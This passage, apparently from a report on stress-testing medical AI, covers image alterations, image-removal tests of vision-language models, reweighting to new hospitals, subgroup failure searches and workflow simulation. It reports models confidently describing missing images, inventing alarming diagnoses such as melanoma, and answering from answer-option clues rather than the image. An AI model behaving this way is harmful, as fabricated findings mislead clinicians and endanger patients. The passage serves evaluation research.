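The network was less consistent under real variation than under artificial variation. Clinics often photograph a lesion several times in one visit, from different angles and distances. The network gave conflicting answers for 24 of the 79 lesions with several photographs (30%).

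The training images included rotated and brightened copies, but this common precaution was not enough. The network was also poorly calibrated on the remote dermatology images, with an expected accuracy of 90.7% and an actual accuracy of 77.2%. Its training data lacked two kinds of growth, and when it labelled these as melanoma, it was about as confident as it was with real melanomas. Most of the patients were older and white, so the results may not hold for darker skin.

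Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, altered image contrast, brightness, sharpness, blur and gamma (which mainly affects the mid-tones), each at six levels of severity. They trained four network designs on 127,118 chest X-rays and also tested them on X-rays from another hospital.

The AUROC usually stayed about the same, but sensitivity and the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold changed. This can happen when a change to the inputs raises or lowers every score together, and a test that reported only the AUROC would miss these differences.

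The size of the effect varied by disease and patient group, with disparities for Black patients, who made up 7% of the main collection. Transformers, a newer network design, were more stable than convolutional networks. But one transformer lost much of this advantage when it was not pretrained on everyday photographs, so pretraining may matter more than the design. Adding altered images to the training data improved stability overall but worsened some networks' results for women.

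*MedFM-Robust* (2026) extends such tests to 40 kinds of alteration and eight types of medical image. When answering questions about altered images, specialist medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, lost 54%. Faults specific to medical imaging made up 28 of the 40 alterations (70%) and 9 of the 15 that most harmed networks that outline structures in images (60%). The paper cites the 9 of 15 as evidence that these faults do disproportionate damage to such networks, but that is less than their share of the alterations tested.

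### Generated test images

Switching scanners changes an image in more complicated ways than adjusting its brightness does. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to imitate these changes. The model converts an X-ray into hidden variables that describe the patient's anatomy. The tester changes the recorded scanner type, and the model rebuilds the image from the same variables. The result should look like an X-ray of the same patient taken on another machine.

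The researchers checked whether changes in performance on generated images predicted the changes on real ones. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners or from patients of one sex, then tested them on the other group. A second experiment used mammograms from four scanners. The table gives the correlation between the changes on generated and real images.

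| Difference between training and test images | Generated images | Best simple alteration | Generated images got the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | weaker | 96% |

These correlations make the method look somewhat better than it is. In the chest X-ray scanner experiment, performance fell on one manufacturer's images and rose on the other's, so a method that predicted both directions correctly would have a high correlation even if it ranked the individual networks poorly. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was lower, at 0.49, compared with 0.13 for the best simple alteration. For mammograms, tests on the generated images predicted the direction of the change correctly but underestimated the losses, especially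 on one older scanner.

The generative model also needed training images from the target scanner, so it cannot test equipment that nobody has used yet. It mainly saves a hospital the work of collecting diagnoses for a large set of images from the new scanner.

### Do artificial changes predict real failures?

The best evidence for simple alterations comes from outside medicine. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares artificially degraded pictures with real ones taken in conditions such as night, fog and snow. Networks that did well on the artificial set as a whole also tended to do well on the real pictures. The correlation was weak for some individual alterations, including brightness and fog, which suggests using a broad set.

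Medical results are less encouraging. *SURE-VQA* (2024) tests models that answer questions about medical images. On questions with a fixed set of answers, the models kept up to 96% of their performance when the images were artificially degraded, but only 61% when the type of question changed. Degrading images is unlikely to predict difficulty with a new type of question, but switching to another type of image also did more harm than any of the artificial changes. The low correlations for simple alterations in Stammel and colleagues' experiments are also discouraging, although each alteration was tested at only one strength and another strength might have worked better.

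If the change is plausible, a failed test reveals a weakness that the hospital should fix or work around. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model is reliable, so before using it the hospital should also try it on unaltered local images, including repeat images of the same patients. A small sample can still miss problems. If none of 100 patients gets conflicting answers, the true rate could still be about 3%.

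### Models that read images and text

Testers can stress multimodal models, which can answer questions about images, by removing the image. In September 2025, Microsoft researchers Gu, Fu and colleagues did this with six leading models in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using 743 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians judged 175 of these impossible to answer without the image, and random guessing would score 20% on them. The table leaves out DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly with and without images.

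| Model | All questions, with image | Without image | Image essential, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer without the image, which is what a clinician would want. The other models may have remembered published questions or used clues in the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to chance (20%). With images, the same change made the questions easier and raised its score to 90.9%.

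Without images, changing the order of the options lowered GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of only ten questions. With images, the same change raised its score slightly. In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, so the drop may not be entirely due to GPT-5 ignoring the images.

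The researchers also read the models' explanations and found that some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image. When a model misread an image at the start, further reasoning often reinforced the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy in every model except o4-mini.

Later models have the same weakness. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six sets of questions, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. When a separate test asked about missing images, leading models confidently described them more than 60% of the time. The medical images that Gemini 3 Pro invented often showed urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. If an image failed to upload, a hospital might still receive an alarming diagnosis.

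Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist on new questions from the same collection, without seeing the X-rays. They propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed 74 to 77% of the questions in each of three sets and lowered GPT-5.1's score on questions about microscope images from 61.5% to 15.4%.

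That cut exaggerates the problem. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so many questions would be removed by luck. The remaining questions are those on which guessing failed, which helps explain a score below chance. The method can compare models, but its scores do not measure how well a model interprets images.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used a more informative test. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. The answer should have stayed the same if both patients had the finding in question or both lacked it, and changed if only one had it. The last two columns of the table count only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. A perfect reader would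 score 0% in the second-to-last column and 100% in the last.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Answers changed, same finding | Answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything, so a test that used only harmless changes would have rated it the most robust of the five. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. The other three models used the image, but not reliably. Part of their shortfall is ordinary error, because a model that misreads the second X-ray may repeat its first answer.

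A text-only model scored 55.3% on the full set, ahead of Mistral and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on one group of questions, but the finding was present in every case in that group, so always answering yes would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, compared with 50% to 73% for the AI systems.

Some models do detect a missing image. In tests by Lotfinia and colleagues, Gemma declined all questions about whether a finding was present when it received no image, and most of them when it received a photograph of a cat instead. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) found that, on Italian clinical questions, blank images lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25% but lowered three other models' accuracy by less than 10%.

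*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) suggests that the problem persists because training data never contain missing or mismatched images, so training does not penalise a model for inventing an image. In its tests across ten subject areas, 46.1% of questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five commercial models. Images improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the area. A hospital therefore needs to run the removal test on its own task, with the model version it plans to use.

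Changing the text can also reveal differences between models that seem equal. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) added noise, emotion and contradictions to patients' stories. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max had performed similarly on the original cases and remained equally good at recognising urgency. But GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgment in 5 of 40 cases with a contradiction.

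*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a test that alters exam questions a model has already answered correctly. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, so testers should also repeat the unaltered questions, as with fixed reference cases.

### Deriving tests from the intended task

A foundation model, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, can receive far more kinds of input than anyone could test. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 50 such models in medicine and biology. For 31.4%, the developers had reported no robustness test. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33.3%, was similar performance on several data sets. This is weak evidence if nobody knows how the data sets differ. Only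 9.8% had a test on data from external sites, 5.9% on deliberately shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data.

Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the problems likely to occur in use and the aspect of performance that must be maintained despite them. Their example for a chatbot that advises on non-prescription medicines includes spelling mistakes, missing patient details, drug interactions, products that do not exist and requests for prescription drugs, which the chatbot should refuse. Their example for a system that drafts reports on MRI scans includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image faults and pictures that are not MRI scans.

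This approach favours realistic errors over random ones. A wrong drug name or a misleading detail in the medical history is more likely to occur and to matter than a change to any five characters in a patient's record, though the random change is easy to define mathematically.

The published examples include no pass marks, so a hospital would have to set its own. For the deterioration score, the specification might require that sensitivity fall by no more than 5 percentage points in any patient group when either the lactate value is deleted or the potassium value is wrong by 0.4 mmol/L.

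## Stress tests that alter the patient mix and operating conditions

A model can fail at a new hospital even when every reading is accurate, because the patients are different or the staff work differently. Testers can simulate many of these differences with records they already have.

### A lower event rate

The simplest test changes only how common the outcome is. At the imaginary hospital, where 10% of patients deteriorate, the score has a PPV of 47%. A hospital that mostly admits healthy people for planned surgery might have an event rate of 2%, or 20 patients in every 1,000. With the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%), the score would raise

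20 × 0.80 = 16 true alerts and 980 × 0.10 = 98 false alerts

so the PPV would be 16/114, or 14%. Nurses would answer 7.1 alerts for each true case, compared with 2.1 at the first hospital. The total number of alerts would fall from 170 to 114, so a simple count would hide the problem. To get back to 2.1 alerts per true case without missing more patients, the score would need a specificity of 98.2%.

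The absence of an alert, however, is more reassuring at the second hospital, where 0.5% of patients without an alert deteriorate, compared with 2.4% at the first. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that only 50 to 61% of AI alerts would be correct among unselected emergency patients. At least 94% of negative results were correct at every event rate it considered. Radiologists can therefore use such a tool to decide which scans to read first, but an alert alone does not justify treatment.

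### Reweighting patients to imitate another hospital

That calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is unlikely if the new hospital has different kinds of patients. Testers can drop this assumption by weighting each patient in the test data. The weight w is the share of that kind of patient at the new hospital divided by their share in the test data, the same ratio that adjusts prediction intervals after a covariate shift.

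If Lᵢ is the loss for patient i, such as 1 for a missed case and 0 for a caught one, the estimated loss at the new hospital is Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the potassium test, 100 of the 1,000 deteriorating patients were on dialysis. When the analyser read 0.4 mmol/L too low, sensitivity was 69% for the dialysis patients and 78% for the others. The table shows what this error would do at hospitals with more dialysis patients. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision.

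| Dialysis share | Weight, dialysis | Weight, others | Sensitivity | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 77.1% | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 30% | 3 | 0.78 | 75.3% | 692 | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 73.5% | 360 | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 8 | 0.22 | 70.8% | 155 | 3.7 points |

When half of the deteriorating patients are on dialysis, overall sensitivity drops by more than the 5 points the hospital allowed. The estimate also becomes less precise as the populations diverge, because it depends more and more on the same 100 people. Precision falls further when the populations differ in several characteristics. If two unrelated characteristics would each cut the effective sample size to 36%, together they cut it to 13%.

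Hospitals can rarely share patient records, but many publish summary tables. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, look for weights that make the averages in one hospital's data match another's published averages. Many sets of weights would do this, so the method chooses the most even one. When it measures evenness by entropy, the weights have the form

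wᵢ = exp(ν·zᵢ) / Σ exp(ν·zⱼ)

where zᵢ lists patient i's characteristics and outcome, and the computer adjusts the coefficients ν until the averages match.

In simulations with 5,000 patients, the model's AUROC was about 0.85 at its own hospital and 0.73 at the other. The method's estimate of the AUROC at the other hospital was off by 0.011 on average when patient characteristics were correlated in similar ways at both hospitals, and by 0.043 when the correlations differed strongly. Summary tables rarely include correlations, so the method could not correct for them. When the correlations differed strongly, the weights were also very uneven, which reduced the effective sample size to at most about 90.

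*Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* tested the method on real records from five large US data sources, and 95% of the AUROC estimates were within 0.03 of the true value.

### The worst group of a given size

Reweighting requires a target population, but a hospital may not know how its patients will change. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate how bad the average loss could be in any group that makes up at least a share a of patients. If μ(z) is the expected loss for patients with characteristics z, the answer is the average of μ(z) over the worst share a:

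Wₐ = minimum over η of { η + (1/a) × average of max[μ(z) − η, 0] }

If eight of ten equally large patient groups have an expected loss of 0.1 and the other two have 0.3, the overall average is 0.14. For the worst fifth of patients, the minimum occurs at η = 0.1. Expected loss exceeds this by 0.2 in a fifth of patients, which averages 0.04 over all patients, so W is 0.1 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.3. For the worst half, W is 0.1 + 0.04/0.5 = 0.18. A hospital can also start from the loss it can accept. If that is 0.2, the model is good enough for every subpopulation that includes at least 40% of patients.

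The search has to use the expected loss, because individual losses are partly luck. If a model makes a wrong decision for 14% of patients, and every patient has the same chance of error, then no group is worse off. But a search that sorted patients by their actual results would put all the errors into the worst fifth, giving that group an error rate of 0.14/0.20 = 70%.

Nobody observes the expected loss directly, so a second model estimates it from patients' characteristics. Li and colleagues train this model on one part of the test data and apply it to the rest, so that it cannot simply memorise the errors. The model may still miss a small group with a high loss if it smooths the differences between patients too much.

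Li and colleagues tested four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using records of 4,788 patients. A simple linear regression did about as well as more complex models, even in the worst-performing 5% of patients, where the models' loss was up to six times the average. That 5% could be defined by any characteristic in the data, including genetic markers, which they describe as a deliberately cautious choice.

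### Changes in test ordering

A search over all characteristics might find that the model does worst for older patients, which is little help to a hospital that wants to know what happens if its doctors order more blood tests. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) therefore lets the tester hold some characteristics fixed. The search for the share a of patients for whom the model does worst must then select that same share at every value of the fixed characteristics. The paper's experiment held demographics and the sepsis rate fixed while the pattern of test orders changed.

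One stress test used a sepsis model built from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, where doctors ordered tests for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients, but its doctors ordered tests for 23% of them. In the first hospital's data, the 39% of patients for whom the model performed worst also had a 23% ordering rate. The model's estimated accuracy for this group was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

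The model performed worst where doctors ordered tests widely instead of selectively, because a test order is then a weaker sign of illness. But even doubling the ordering rate reduced its performance only slightly. A second model, designed to be stable under such changes, was significantly better only when the worst-performing group made up a tenth of patients or fewer.

This is a single successful prediction between two related hospitals. Accuracy is also a poor measure for a rare disease. Only 2.1% of the visits involved sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be 97.9% accurate. Li and colleagues dispute part of the statistical proof and argue that the method does not properly correct for errors in the estimated losses. If they are right, the method's confidence intervals may be unreliable.

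The worst case may also be one that no hospital would produce. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give an example in which the worst 20% corresponds to testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. They prefer to specify how test ordering might change and to limit the size of the change. For example, if doctors order lactate for 40% of deteriorating patients and a new policy would raise this to 80%, each tested patient in that group gets a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2 and each untested one 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. This assumes that the newly tested patients would resemble those already tested. Large weights again make the estimate imprecise, so Thams and colleagues also derive an approximation for small changes that needs no weights.

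A later clinical paper, *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, uses the same idea. It plots a model's AUROC in its worst-performing subset against the size of that subset. There are 91 characteristics available to define the subset, and a separate search for named groups then describes the patients in it. Finding a group for which a model performs poorly does not guarantee a remedy. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, no training method designed to help the worst-off groups consistently beat ordinary training.

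### Missing, late and frozen results

Operating conditions can change while the patients stay the same. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested how missing data affect the VC-MAES deterioration score in 6,039 patient encounters at a South Korean hospital. The score's software fills gaps with the patient's last value or, if there is none, a normal value.

| Data available to the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
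| All variables, usual method for gaps | 0.918 |
| Vital signs and age only | 0.896 |
| All variables, gaps filled with values near the average | 0.885 |
| All variables, gaps filled by multiple imputation | 0.827 |

Multiple imputation did more harm than removing everything except vital signs and age. One likely reason is that a normal value may be a better guess than an imputed one, since clinicians often skip tests in patients who seem stable (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2025, *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity*). Testers should therefore fill in missing values with the same program the hospital will use.

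A failed data feed removes the results of sick and stable patients alike, but bedside observations can be missing more often when something is wrong with the patient. In *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) examined 16,795 sets of observations from 200 surgical patients. Of the incomplete sets, 15.1% contained a value that should have led to an alert, compared with 7.6% of the complete ones. Deleting values at random would understate the danger of such gaps, so testers should also delete more values from the sicker patients.

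If the software carries old values forward, a failed laboratory feed may leave no visible gap in the data. A patient whose last recorded lactate was normal would keep a low predicted risk even after the true lactate had risen. To test for this, the hospital can freeze all laboratory values in past records for 12 or 24 hours and count the missed alerts.

Laboratory results can also be correct but late. Of the 80 cases that the imaginary score catches per 1,000 patients, perhaps 30 cross the threshold only when a laboratory result arrives. If results take three hours longer than usual and 12 of those 30 patients deteriorate in the meantime, useful sensitivity falls from 80% to 68%. The test has to replay each record using the time each result reached the software, because using the time of the blood draw would make the score look faster than it is.

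### Alert thresholds and staff capacity

Changing the alert threshold can leave whole categories of patients without alarms. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms. When each symptom had its own threshold, set to raise an alarm before 10% of treatments, at least one alarm preceded 35.7% of treatments. Using a single risk threshold of 41% for every symptom cut this combined rate to 10%. The PPV rose for seven symptoms, but the system raised no alarms for nausea or anxiety.

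Even a fixed threshold can produce more alerts over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one hospital, false alarms increased for all three models although the AUROC and event rates stayed similar. The probable cause was that patients' records contained more observations each year. A hospital could test for this weakness in advance by removing some observations from recent records and checking whether the number of alerts falls.

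The effect of extra alerts depends on the capacity of the staff who answer them. Suppose a nurse can answer eight alerts per shift, and alerts arrive independently at an average of six per shift. In about 15% of shifts, the nurse will receive more alerts than they can answer. If the average rises to nine, this will happen in about 54% of shifts.

### Simulating the path from alert to treatment

A workflow simulation follows patients through every step between a prediction and a treatment, and counts those who drop out or wait too long. APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* demonstrates a software library for running such simulations, using the example of peripheral artery disease (PAD), a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs. Its simulation draws about 35 patients a day for 500 days from 4,452 real patients with known diagnoses and risk scores.

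In one version, the alert appears while the patient is with a doctor. The doctor has an 80% chance of reading it and then a 95% chance of ordering a test of blood flow. Patients who need a specialist have an 80% chance of completing the referral. Of 100 such patients whom the model correctly flags, only about 61 (100 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80) schedule an appointment. The tutorial cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. If doctors acted on only 4%, about three patients would schedule an appointment, and a more accurate model could hardly help.

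The specialist sees two patients a day on three days a week, and anyone who can't get an appointment within 30 days goes untreated. If eight patients a week need one of the six appointments, two a week will eventually go untreated. With a first-come, first-served waiting list, the wait would take about three months to reach 30 days, so a short trial of the model could look like a success.

APLUS then assigns a value to each outcome, where 1 is a year in full health. Moderate disease scores 0.85 untreated and 0.90 with medication, while a healthy person on unnecessary medication scores 0.95. One unnecessary prescription therefore cancels out the benefit of treating one moderate case. In a second version of the workflow, a team of nurses receives each day's predictions and can follow up the highest-risk patients first. A hospital can compare the two versions before hiring staff.

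The timing of a prediction can matter as much as capacity. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compares models that can predict readmission as soon as surgery ends with models that can do so only on the day of discharge. A prediction made on the day of discharge is useless if the clinician who should act on it is fully booked that day.

A simulation also has to account for what staff would do without the model. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* studied models meant to improve end-of-life care, each of which would have raised about six alerts a day. After the researchers allowed for routine care, only two of the models could add any benefit at a realistic number of alerts.

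All of these results depend on assumed probabilities. *Evaluating the Resilience of ICU Nurse Staffing Standard Operating Procedures* warns against treating its simulated adverse event rates as estimates of real ones, because they depend on constants taken from the literature. A hospital should vary each uncertain probability and check whether its preferred workflow still performs best.

### Patients and changes that old records do not contain

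As with prediction intervals, weighting cannot make up for patients who are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where events occur that never appear in emergency department records. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) warns that estimates may remain biased even when a type of patient is present but rare.

The gap is easy to detect if the new hospital's average age is 8, because no weighting of adult records can match it. But if half the hospital's patients are children and half are elderly, their average age might be 45, which weighted adult records can match. El-Hay and Yanover therefore treat a failure to match the averages as proof of a problem, but a successful match does not rule one out.

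Weighting also cannot simulate concept drift, because it corrects only covariate shift. The hospital could imitate a treatment that halves every risk by relabeling half of the past deteriorations as recoveries, but this would show only the consequences of an assumed effect.

Evidence about a changed relation between predictors and outcome has to come from another source. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) used a published meta-analysis to weight the training data of prognostic models for patients who had surgery and chemotherapy. For four of the five training cohorts, this weighting improved the models' average calibration in other cohorts. Correcting for patient mix as well tended to give worse results, probably because the data were too limited to estimate the extra weights reliably.

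## Finding patient groups in which a model fails

Suppose one in ten of the imaginary hospital's deteriorating patients has chronic lung disease. If the score catches only 53% of these patients but 83% of the others, its overall sensitivity is 0.1 × 53% + 0.9 × 83% = 80%. A score that caught 80% of both groups would have the same overall sensitivity, so the hospital has to measure sensitivity in each group to find the difference.

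### When the best model on average is worse for most patients

Averages can also mislead a hospital that is choosing between models. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 networks to detect whether a chest X-ray showed an abnormal finding. They used images from four collections for training and 71,433 images from a fifth for testing. Networks that did better on images from the first four collections usually did better on the fifth too, with a correlation of 0.86.

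The researchers then used an algorithm, OODSelect, to look for images that break this rule. It starts with a table of which networks classified which images correctly, then adjusts its selection of images to make the correlation as low as possible. When it selected 55,000 images, 77% of the new collection, the correlation was −0.60. A better network might lose 1 percentage point of accuracy on these images and gain 10 on the remaining 23%, so its average would still rise by 1.5 points.

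A search like this can pick up chance patterns, so the researchers used one set of networks to select the images and another to measure the correlation. The result was weaker but still held when the networks in the two sets had different designs. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, because the correlation was close to zero for the images that networks most often got wrong.

MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying the best model could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The chest X-ray result is less extreme, since a correlation of −0.60 means better networks tended to do worse on the selected images, but the best one need not have come last. The affected patients are also hard to recognise. One category of pleural abnormality (in the lining of the lungs) was present in 68% of the selected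 images and 61% of all images, too small a difference to identify them.

### Groups chosen in advance

The simplest check is to break down a model's results by attributes already in the records, such as age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and scanner. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* reports that companies' submissions may also break results down by disease subtype or lesion size. Few of these breakdowns are public. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of FDA-approved devices in which fewer than 19% had results by age group and fewer than 4% had information on race or ethnicity.

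Researchers mostly check the groups that discrimination law protects. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Of these, 90% examined demographic groups, 19% socioeconomic groups, 14% clinical groups, and 5% groups defined by hospital or equipment. None examined disability.

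Mahamadou and colleagues also asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford Health Care whom three AI tools might harm. The answers produced 11 groups, most of them specific to one tool:

- **LabAlert** identifies blood tests that are unlikely to show a change. A clinician worried about patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed, who need daily tests even if their recent results are stable. Others named patients on dialysis or chemotherapy.
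- **HeartRead** looks for a rare thickening of the heart muscle in electrocardiograms. A developer pointed out that a pattern suggesting this disease can be normal in young Black athletes.
- **SendOff** predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Patients and clinicians named people with limited English, who may not understand their discharge instructions, and people without stable housing.

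None of the 73 studies had examined patients with limited English. The interviews, all from a single health system, recorded concerns rather than measured failures. A hospital can still use these concerns as a short list to test if it records details such as interpreter use and housing.

Whether a model appears to fail in a patient group also depends on the measure used. A skin cancer model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% in two groups would have an accuracy of 94% in the group where 2% of lesions are malignant and 88% in the group where 20% are. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) reports this pattern in a real model, whose accuracy differed significantly between groups although its AUROC did not.

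They also tested a model that identifies chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. The model ranked Black and white patients' images about equally well, and again the AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups. But with a single threshold, the share of abnormal X-rays that it wrongly classified as clear differed between them.

### Hidden stratification

Some patient groups have no label in the records. A diagnosis such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a model may fail on one of them while its average performance remains high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem hidden stratification and tried three ways of finding it.

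In the first approach, a radiologist lists the subtypes in advance and labels the test images. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1% overall, but its sensitivity was only 90.0% for subtle fractures, where a doctor would most want help. The 90.0% is imprecise because there were only 38 subtle fractures.

In the second, a radiologist reviews the model's mistakes. A network for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) often missed cases without a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected performance on treated patients, who are in much less danger than untreated ones.

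The third way is to cluster the images automatically by their representations inside the network. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The same technique did not separate the known subtypes in X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands.

### AFISP

Automatic search can also work on patient records. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed a method called AFISP for *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*. They tested it on a model that predicts deterioration, using 60,998 admissions to five hospitals. The model had trained at only one of the five. AFISP has four steps:

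1. The user supplies the model, the test records, a minimum acceptable performance and a list of characteristics. Here the minimum was an AUROC of 0.944, which a simpler model had achieved, and most of the 91 characteristics were diagnoses.
2. AFISP finds the largest worst-case subset in which performance is below the minimum. This was about a tenth of the patients.
3. A program called SIRUS builds many decision trees to distinguish these patients from the rest. It keeps rules that recur across the trees, each with up to three characteristics.
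4. AFISP calculates the AUROC in each group that a rule defines. It keeps groups that are significantly below the minimum after correction for the number of tests, and drops those with only a small difference in expected loss.

Thirteen groups remained, including these:

| Patients | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60,998 | 0.986 |
| Anaemia and lung disease | 562 | 0.81 |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 |
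| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 |

Nine of the 13 groups combined two or more characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would not have found them in that form. An exhaustive search of 34,716 possible groups flagged 748, including all 13, but most of these overlapped heavily. In simulations with one planted group, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and AFISP found it 83% of the time, but AFISP is much faster when there are many characteristics.

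The gaps may overstate how badly the model performs in these groups. Much of an AUROC of 0.986 can come from easy comparisons between very sick patients and fairly healthy ones. A group where everyone has sepsis has few such comparisons, so the AUROC would fall even if the model's predictions for these patients were as good as possible. AFISP also found and tested its groups in the same records, which tends to exaggerate gaps.

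### Discovering groups in images

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, presented a method for images at the MICCAI conference in 2025. It simplifies an earlier algorithm called DOMINO:

1. An outside network, CLIP, converts each image into a representation. CLIP learned from everyday pictures, so it may pick up features that the medical model ignores.
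2. The method adds the medical model's prediction for the image.
3. It sorts a set of validation images into 15 clusters by fitting a mixture of normal distributions. A setting called γ determines how much the predictions count relative to the images' appearance.
4. It assigns new test images to these clusters. Only then does it use the true diagnoses, to measure performance in each cluster.

To check the method, the researchers added artificial marks to X-rays so that they knew the true groups, and the method separated them. They then applied it to a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 22,281 real test images. The 2026 study gives the range of results across groups.

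| Measure | Groups based on recorded attributes | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |

Some of this difference arises because the method sorts images partly by the model's predictions, so it can put images the model classifies as positive into one cluster. Sensitivity in that cluster will be close to 100% and specificity close to zero, whatever the patients have in common. One discovered group had this pattern, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, and it was the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from the rest. The same effect may explain why another model's accuracy was 5% in a group of 738 skin lesions, 17 of them malignant.

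One of the more informative groups contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggested that the model was using the device as a sign of heart disease. Retraining to improve results in this group raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. The test had at most 200 such images, so the gain could be due to chance.

### How many patients a group needs

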